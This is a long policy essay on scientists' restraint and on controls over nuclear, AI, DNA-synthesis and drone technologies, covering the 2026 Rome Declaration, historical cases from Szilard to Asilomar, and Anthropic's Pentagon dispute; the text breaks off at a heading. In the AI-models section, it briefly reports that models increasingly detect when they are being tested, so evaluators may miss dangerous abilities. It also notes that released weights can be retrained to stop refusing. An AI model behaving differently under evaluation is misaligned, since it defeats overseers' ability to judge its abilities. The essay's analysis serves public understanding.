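More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended a meeting at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026. It ended with the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). A slightly reworded version, the *Rome Declaration* (2026), is open for others to sign.

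The declaration's main demands on nuclear weapons are that no automated system should make the final decision to launch, and that states should adopt a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The treaty would be more important, because AI can influence a launch decision without making it. But the declaration does not define "reckless", so a government could accept the treaty and insist that its own warning software was not reckless. The participants also ask each nuclear state to conduct "fail-safe reviews" to look for ways that somebody could use AI to manipulate its forces.

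Some of the organisers think a treaty on AI would not be enough. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) helped initiate the meeting. In Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), its chair, Ruth Mitchell, says that the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed" and concludes that states must eliminate the weapons. If she is right about AI, a treaty against reckless integration would come too late. The declaration asks for both such a treaty and negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within an agreed time limit.

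The participants want governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown in AI development possible. They also say that nobody should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it. In this process, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with no people involved. The 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety was stricter, saying that no system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Under the Rome wording, a company could let the process run by itself as long as somebody was watching and could stop it.

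Clarke cites Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who considers the declaration a useful starting point and thinks its practical value depends on governments turning it into rules.

Two weeks later, employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that their companies may be close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control what it produces. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These might include ways to verify that a rival is also slowing down.

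The number of signers rose quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as a request for tools that governments and companies could use if a slowdown became necessary. Despite its title, the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Clarke calls the request vague. The signers explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. That is a fair description of their position, but it also means that signing changes nothing about their work. One signer, John Schulman,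 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

Other people want far more. The Future of Life Institute has collected 134,015 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

### How the statements compare

| Statement | Signers | Who would have to act | Main promise or demand | Check on compliance |
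|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | 5,218 | The signers | No part in developing, making, trading or using them | None |
| Protein designers' commitments, March 2024 | 186 | The signers | Avoid harmful research; buy only screened DNA | Reports by colleagues |
| Mirror-life warning, December 2024 | 38 authors | Other scientists and funders | Do not create mirror bacteria | Some funders refuse to pay |
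| Chicago declaration, July 2025 | 129 laureates, plus experts | Nuclear-armed states | Human control, more time, two people | None |
| AI red lines, September 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | All governments | Enforceable bans by the end of 2026 | International body proposed |
| Quantum manifesto, January 2026 | Over 250 | The signers, universities and funders | No military use or funding | Public database proposed |
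| DNA screening letter, June 2026 | Scientists, AI company heads, former officials | US Congress | Compulsory screening and records | Would depend on the law |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Over 200 participants at the meeting | Governments and AI companies | Treaty on AI in nuclear command; human launch decisions | Verification proposed for an AI slowdown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,324 | US government | Develop the tools for a slowdown | None |

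Adding up the signatures would count some people more than once. The Harvard geneticist George Church signed the protein commitments and the call for red lines, and co-wrote the mirror-life warning. Russell signed the 2018 pledge and the call for red lines, and backed the letter in The Nation. Pachocki signed the call for red lines and *Pacing the Frontier*.

The statements on weapons mostly agree that people should decide whether to kill, but they differ on how much of the decision this covers. The 2018 pledge rejects letting a machine make any decision to take a human life. The Chicago declaration asks for human control over nuclear command as a whole, and the Rome Declaration adds a specific rule about the final launch decision. A leader who approved a launch after ten seconds because an AI system recommended it would satisfy that rule without exercising meaningful human control.

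Scientists disagree more about secrecy. Protein designers want secure meetings to discuss risks, and they warn that safety tests could provide "roadmaps for misuse". They also say nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to limit open science. The quantum scientists see secrecy mainly as a way for armies to hide their influence, which is why Cattaneo wants to end classified work in public institutes. Both positions make sense for their own fields, since revealing who paid for a sensor does little harm, but explaining exactly how a biological design tool could help an attacker might do a great deal.

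They also trust governments to different degrees. In *Pacing the Frontier*, developers ask the US government for help, while the quantum scientists worry that governments, including democratic ones, will misuse scientific advances.

### All military work, or only some weapons?

The deepest disagreement is over whether scientists should refuse military work in general. Suppose a defence ministry offers a university money for a quantum sensor that would let rescue helicopters navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The university should decline under the quantum manifesto, because both the purpose and the money are military. The 2018 pledge and the Rome Declaration would not rule the project out. If the ministry instead wanted software that let drones choose which people to attack, both the 2018 pledge and the manifesto would rule it out.

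The protein designers' commitments do not mention military funding. The signers include a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They all promise to help develop vaccines and treatments in an outbreak, and a defence ministry might well pay for some of that work.

AI companies and their staff have mostly argued for narrow limits on military use. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out using its AI for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. According to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to keep the same limits.

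A general refusal is easier to apply than a promise to avoid only autonomous weapons, because scientists usually know who is paying for a project but can seldom know where the results will end up. For example, a sensor that guides a rescue helicopter could also guide an armed drone. A scientist who makes only the narrower promise may keep it for a whole career and still write much of the software used in an autonomous weapon.

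But a general refusal also rules out a lot of work that most people would consider harmless or good. It rules out an interceptor that protects a Ukrainian city from drones as well as the drones themselves. The quantum scientists answer that rearmament makes war more likely and that diplomacy and treaties are the way to keep the peace. Scientists who reject this political view may still agree that nobody should build a weapon that kills thousands of people.

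Narrower promises therefore seem more useful for limiting weapons of mass destruction, provided they specify something outsiders can recognise, such as an unscreened DNA order or a mirror bacterium. The quantum manifesto addresses a broader problem, military influence on universities, and most of the research it would stop has little to do with weapons of mass destruction.

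## Whether restraint by scientists reduces the danger

Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous knowledge or work since before the atomic bomb existed. Four attempts between 1939 and 1975 succeeded to very different degrees, and their results give some idea of when restraint works.

### Szilard and the fission results

In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, the result could be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject so that German scientists would not learn from them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

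Szilard and his friends designed their plan to burden scientists as little as possible. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

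Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its fission research from publication. Szilard had written to Joliot in February and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came for weeks, and in March the French reported that fission releases neutrons. When the proposal arrived, they doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. They also believed in open science, feared losing credit and research money, and had seen a mistaken news report that the Americans had already published the same discovery. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and the Columbia group published its own results.

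Physicists had more success in 1940. Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for reactors. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper suggesting that reactors could produce the element later named plutonium. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission, with no government involvement.

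This secrecy may have hindered Germany's nuclear research. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare material they chose instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But a halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

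The physicists were also holding back publications, not work on the weapon itself. In 1939 Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to support uranium research, so he was helping the United States start work on a bomb while trying to slow Germany's.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the American-led Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

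Rotblat's colleagues had little chance to follow his example, because the security chief insisted that he tell nobody his real reason for leaving. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others with similar doubts stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

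The project tested a bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. In July 1945, 70 of its scientists signed a petition, drafted by Szilard, asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to accept stated surrender terms before he used the weapon, but it never reached him. By the time the bomb worked, the government no longer needed much from the scientists who had put off the argument until then. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb either, but it left him free to campaign against later nuclear weapons.

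### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. The 11 signers also included Rotblat and Joliot, who had turned Szilard down. They urged governments to acknowledge that war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully, and they invited scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to a long series of conferences.

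Governments did not do what the manifesto asked, and the world's nuclear arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1955 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But Pugwash let Soviet and American scientists, some of whom advised their governments, discuss technical problems such as how to detect secret nuclear tests. Many participants believed these talks helped bring about the 1963 ban on all but underground tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

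It is hard to tell how much difference the scientists' talks made, since governments also had to deal with public alarm about fallout and the cost of the arms race. Any influence came from contact with officials, not from refusing to work for them. Scientists who had cut all ties with their governments would have had more trouble getting officials to listen.

### Asilomar

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria might acquire genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Several of the eleven worked in the field. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

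About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded limits. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines. A university that broke them could lose its grants.

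The accidents that people feared did not happen, and within a few years NIH relaxed the rules as scientists found evidence that the risks were smaller than they had thought. The limits may therefore have prevented very little, but they had few drawbacks and gave scientists time to study the risks.

The Asilomar organisers deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was expanding a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons. Grant conditions and the disapproval of colleagues could not stop scientists in a state laboratory, who did not need grants or publications.

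### Conditions that helped

| Episode | Who had to agree | Clear line? | Who could enforce it? | Military demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories | Yes | Nobody | Just beginning | One team refused and the plan collapsed |
| Fission results, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Yes | Journals | Growing, but compatible with secrecy | Held |
| Leaving the bomb project, 1944 | Thousands of staff | Yes | Nobody | Very strong | One scientist left |
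| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Governments | No | Nobody | Very strong | Arsenals grew, though some treaties followed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A limited number of laboratories | Mostly | Funders | Weak in open research | Held outside secret programmes |

Restraint lasted where few groups had to agree, those groups could tell what would break the agreement, and a funder or journal could enforce it. It also helped if armies did not want the work, or at least if their aims did not conflict with what the scientists were asking. In 1940 the approach of war made secrecy easier, because physicists who normally opposed it began to think as if they were at war.

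Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they help in judging the recent appeals. The request not to create mirror bacteria resembles Asilomar because few laboratories are involved, funders are cooperative and the work has no obvious military use. Autonomous drones are closer to the atomic bomb project in 1944, since armies want them badly and thousands of engineers know how to work on them.

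### "Someone else will do it"

Scientists who are asked to refuse military work often answer that their refusal would change nothing. Suppose that ten teams could build a dangerous technology and that each independently abstains with a probability of 0.9. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

| Capable teams | Chance that each abstains | Chance that at least one proceeds |
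|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 27% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A large majority in favour of restraint is not enough when many teams are capable of doing the work. Even in 1939, when only a few teams were, Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan to withhold fission results from publication.

On the same numbers, though, the excuse that "someone else will do it" is wrong about two times in five. If a team that would otherwise certainly go ahead abstains, the chance that at least one of the other nine proceeds is 61 per cent. With a hundred capable teams, each abstaining with a probability of 0.9, the excuse would almost always be right. Scientists who abstain are therefore much more likely to prevent the work in a small field than in a large one.

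The calculation also assumes that the teams decide independently. If all ten depended on one funder, and that funder had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of anyone proceeding would fall from 65 to 10 per cent. A funder's decision can therefore reduce the danger more than many individual signatures. Competition increases the danger, because a team that thinks a rival has started is less likely to abstain.

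Some people also stay because a less careful person may replace them. That can be a valid reason, especially where safety depends on a few experts. But it requires enough influence to change the result, which the scientists who signed the 1945 petition did not have.

### What delay and stigma can achieve

Even restraint that eventually fails can delay dangerous work. Suppose each of ten teams has a 10 per cent chance of starting the work in a given year. On average, the first will start after about a year and a half. If a pledge or a funding ban lowers each team's chance to 1 per cent a year, the average wait grows to about ten and a half years.

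Nine extra years would be enough to develop vaccines, replace vulnerable encryption or negotiate a treaty, but only if somebody used the time for that. Researchers might also learn in that time that the danger was smaller than people feared, as happened after Asilomar. A delay is less attractive if it means that the first team to start works in secret and takes fewer precautions.

Stigma works by making a project embarrassing to join or fund, even if it doesn't persuade everyone. A weapons programme that can't recruit the best people may take longer, and officials who oppose it can cite the scientists' objections. Stigma requires scientists to refuse publicly, which Rotblat could not do in 1944. It can also fade when a war makes the same work look patriotic.

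### Do democracies need their scientists?

Rotblat joined the bomb project because a dictatorship might otherwise get the weapon first, and many scientists still give that reason for doing military research. Restraint by scientists who are free to refuse could weaken the countries that give them that freedom. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) notes that China has made the fusion of military and civilian research a national policy and has brought major universities into AI weapons programmes. A pledge signed only by Western researchers would not stop those universities from doing this work.

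The head of a leading German university wanted more military research to defend "freedom and democracy". Quantum Scientists for Disarmament reply that the research may outlast the liberal government it was done for.

The reply is strongest for knowledge that stays useful for a long time. A design for an interceptor drone may be out of date within a year, while a method of making a disease more dangerous could remain useful for decades, whatever governments come to power. The reply is weaker for a country under attack, because losing a war can also put an illiberal government in charge of its laboratories.

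Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a different problem that also applies to democracies. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers a country loses, which makes it politically easier to start a war. Better weapons might then lead to more wars, even if each war killed fewer civilians.

The Manhattan Project supports arguments both for and against restraint. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, and few people would have wanted Germany to be the only country working on one. But almost everybody kept working after that fear ended, and the weapon acquired other purposes. Scientists who accept military work because of a particular threat would do well to decide beforehand what would make them stop. Even that may not be enough, as Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not be sure he would act differently in a similar situation.

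### Refusing only the military half

Many scientists would like to do only the civilian part of dual-use work, but anyone can use the methods they publish. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give facial recognition, navigation and robotics as examples of AI research that is dual-use by nature. Rotblat dealt with the problem by switching to the medical uses of nuclear physics for the rest of his academic career. Most AI researchers have no comparable field to move to, because armies can use nearly all general improvements in AI.

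Scientists can still refuse the later steps, such as adapting a general method to a particular weapon, training it on military data or doing classified tests. An army would then have to find other people for that work. This is a real obstacle only if the skills are rare, because otherwise any competent engineer could finish the job. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities and companies to state publicly how much military work they accept, which would at least let students and staff know before they join.

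Scientists find it harder to refuse military work when they need the money. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament point out that for universities in poorer countries, grants from foreign defence departments can pay for projects and staff that would otherwise have no support. In an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a former student in a quantum physics laboratory recalls a supervisor saying ruefully that the best way to win funding was to mention possible uses in future weapons. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some "military" research is ordinary physics presented as useful for weapons, and refusing the money for such a project would hurt the laboratory more than the army.

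Szilard saw that restraint hurts young scientists' careers most, because they have not yet made their names. When he pressed the American government's uranium committee to act on secrecy, he suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of scientists who gave up publishing. The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and the quantum manifesto call for similar sacrifices but offer no compensation.

### When companies refuse

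Companies can withhold more than an individual scientist can, but they also answer to shareholders and face competitors. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven.

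Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them to support national security. That July, Google won one of four Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Dropping the promise doesn't mean that Google builds autonomous weapons. But the company had made the rule itself and could end it without anyone else's agreement, which it did less than seven years later, when the market and the politics had changed.

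Anthropic, which won another of the four contracts, kept two limits on military use and suffered consequences. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company let the military use its Claude models for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

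Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told the company on 24 February 2026 that he "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to agree. The company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Hegseth was right that he could find other suppliers. OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with The Department of War* that it had agreed to provide AI for classified systems, and dated the deal to around Anthropic's deadline. This doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the two uses Anthropic had refused. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised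 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed that majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court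 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

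Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the main argument against Anthropic, that the supplier of a critical military system should not keep control over lawful uses of it. The concern is serious because commanders need to know that a system will work when they need it. It is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on non-military work, particularly as the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used its models.

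That weakness also limits what the company's refusal can achieve. It refused in its contract to permit two uses of one family of models, and the Pentagon found replacements within months. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, and *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill that would stop the government from designating American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms. Such a law would let a company refuse a contract without risking the rest of its business, though it would not make the Pentagon accept anyone's limits. With several capable suppliers, at least one is already likely to agree, and fewer will refuse if the government can punish them for it.

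## Controls on AI models, DNA orders, drone parts and quantum machines

Fissile material is unusually easy to control because every nuclear weapon needs it, few facilities can make it, and inspectors can weigh it. For AI models, synthetic DNA, drones and quantum computers, companies or officials also carry out checks and decide who may have what. These checks work best when everyone who wants to do harm has to pass them to get something scarce. The four technologies differ widely in whether such an item exists.

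### AI models

The company that runs a model controls access to it and mostly sets its own rules. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

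For weapons, the main test in the frameworks is whether a model would let non-experts reliably produce and use one. Gupta and colleagues note that companies measure this quite differently. In its own study, Amazon defined a non-expert in biology as someone who had taken at least one college course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in them, and the imaginary attacks had to aim for at least 100 casualties. A company that tested complete beginners, or working biologists, could reach a different conclusion about the same model.

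The verdict also depends on what the model is compared with. Amazon used ordinary internet search as the baseline. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses how much a model adds to the tools that people had in 2021. This fixed baseline counts gains that build up over successive models. If five models in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, together they would multiply it by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), but none of them might look alarming when compared only with the one before.

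Companies have added safeguards without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic strengthened them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent in July. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds so that it can add protection early.

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, and use separate programs to monitor conversations in case a model doesn't refuse. Anthropic's programs check both the question and the answer and can stop a reply partway through. OpenAI introduced a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower model, which checks whether the content is dangerous. Staff can then close the user's account.

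Such filters inevitably block honest people. Suppose 100 out of ten million conversations about biology are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would block about 10,000 harmless conversations, which is roughly 99 per cent of all those it blocked. Many would come from scientists working on vaccines or diagnostics, because their questions most resemble an attacker's. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore offered vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions, but a trained insider with bad intentions would probably pass the vetting. The five cases of risky research that Anthropic reported all involved scientists.

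Outsiders can't easily tell how well these controls work. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of companies' reports on their AI models, which found that no report met a standard set of criteria for disclosing chemical and biological tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when somebody is testing them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Most of these measures are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write some into law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most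 capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

None of these safeguards works well once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer can't undo the release. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it to stop refusing, and run it on their own machines, where no company sees the questions. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data protects better, although someone with the right data could still train the model on it. The best open-weight models have tended to trail the leading closed ones by months, so strict controls on closed models mostly delay access to a given ability.

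Specialised biological tools are even more open, and few have any safeguards against misuse. Academic groups release many of them and have no staff to monitor users. Checking DNA orders is a more useful way to control designs made with these tools.

### DNA orders

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds broad agreement among recent guidelines on how companies that make DNA to order should screen orders. Under these guidelines, the company verifies every customer's identity and compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it also checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. The company may still fill such an order, for example for a university laboratory with the right permits.

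Sellers adopted these checks voluntarily in the late 2000s, after incidents such as a supplier selling a fragment of smallpox DNA to a buyer it had not properly vetted. The checks remain patchy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of DNA that is screened is higher than this suggests, because the largest companies generally screen their orders. But large companies make mistakes too. In one test, 36 of 38 providers supplied genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. AI-designed sequences have also exposed a weakness in screening software, which major providers have since updated.

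On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the standards agency NIST will test the screening services and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance.

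A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Except for limited offline use, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

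The policy does not cover people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such people carry out 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells to both groups may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, the rules also don't cover machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require it. In the same summary, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

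Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to private customers. The Senate bill directs the Commerce Department to require sellers to check orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market. They have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules could also favour large companies over small ones that find compliance harder.

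No major market yet requires every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Britain has had detailed but voluntary guidance since October 2024, and ministers were considering a legal requirement in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would cover all sellers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. France regulates listed synthetic sequences but has not told sellers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. China and India have no national policy, though two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to an industry group whose members agree to screen.

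Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They also estimate that a US requirement might plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign companies would comply to keep their American customers. They wrote this before the November policy, which gives those companies a weaker incentive because it applies only to federally funded buyers.

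Some dangerous DNA orders could get through even if most suppliers screened them. The charity Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a particular dangerous order, 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one filling the order (1 − 0.72³), but also a 98 per cent chance of at least one stopping it (1 − 0.28³).

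A buyer whose order is quietly refused can try another supplier, but the first refusal may end the attempt if the supplier alerts the police. The new American policy therefore requires suppliers to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. This may be the policy's most valuable provision.

Buyers with bad intentions will seek out DNA suppliers that don't screen orders if they can identify them, so Monrad and colleagues want to keep that uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with a public list of approved suppliers. Honest researchers need the list in order to comply, but it also shows which suppliers are missing. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of the conflict.

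### Drones

Governments control drones mainly through export rules. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 states coordinate these rules, is strictest about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar agreement on military and dual-use goods, covers drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that fly for less time but can take off in strong wind.

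These limits apply to each machine separately, which suits missiles and large military drones much better than swarms. A thousand small drones with one kilogram each would carry a tonne in total, but none would come close to the missile regime's limit.

China probably has the most influence over small drones, because it makes most of them and many of their parts. Since September 2023 it has required export licences for some of the more capable models and components, and it prohibits exports of any civilian drone for military use. Yet Russia and Ukraine make millions of small drones a year. Hundreds of American components have been found in Russian unmanned systems, which shows that sanctions have done little to keep ordinary electronics from a determined state.

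A small drone consists of motors, a battery, a camera and a processor, and manufacturers sell similar parts for toys, phones and farm equipment. Choussat argues that controls fail because drone development has no obvious point for intervention and because drones have legitimate civilian and military uses. Unlike a DNA order, an order for motors reveals almost nothing about what the buyer intends. He adds that Russia and China have been willing to help allies with military designs, so a country cut off from one supplier could turn to another.

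He is right about single drones, but large orders might be easier to notice. A quadcopter needs four motors, so a thousand quadcopters need 4,000, which is an unusually large order for a hobby shop but a tiny share of factory output. European law already requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that people could use to make explosives, and governments could ask drone sellers to do the same. A patient buyer might still avoid attention, and a state could order from its own factories.

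Explosives are a better target for controls, at least against terrorists, because most countries already restrict them and a drone without a weapon is much less dangerous. These controls don't stop governments, which have their own explosives.

### Quantum machines

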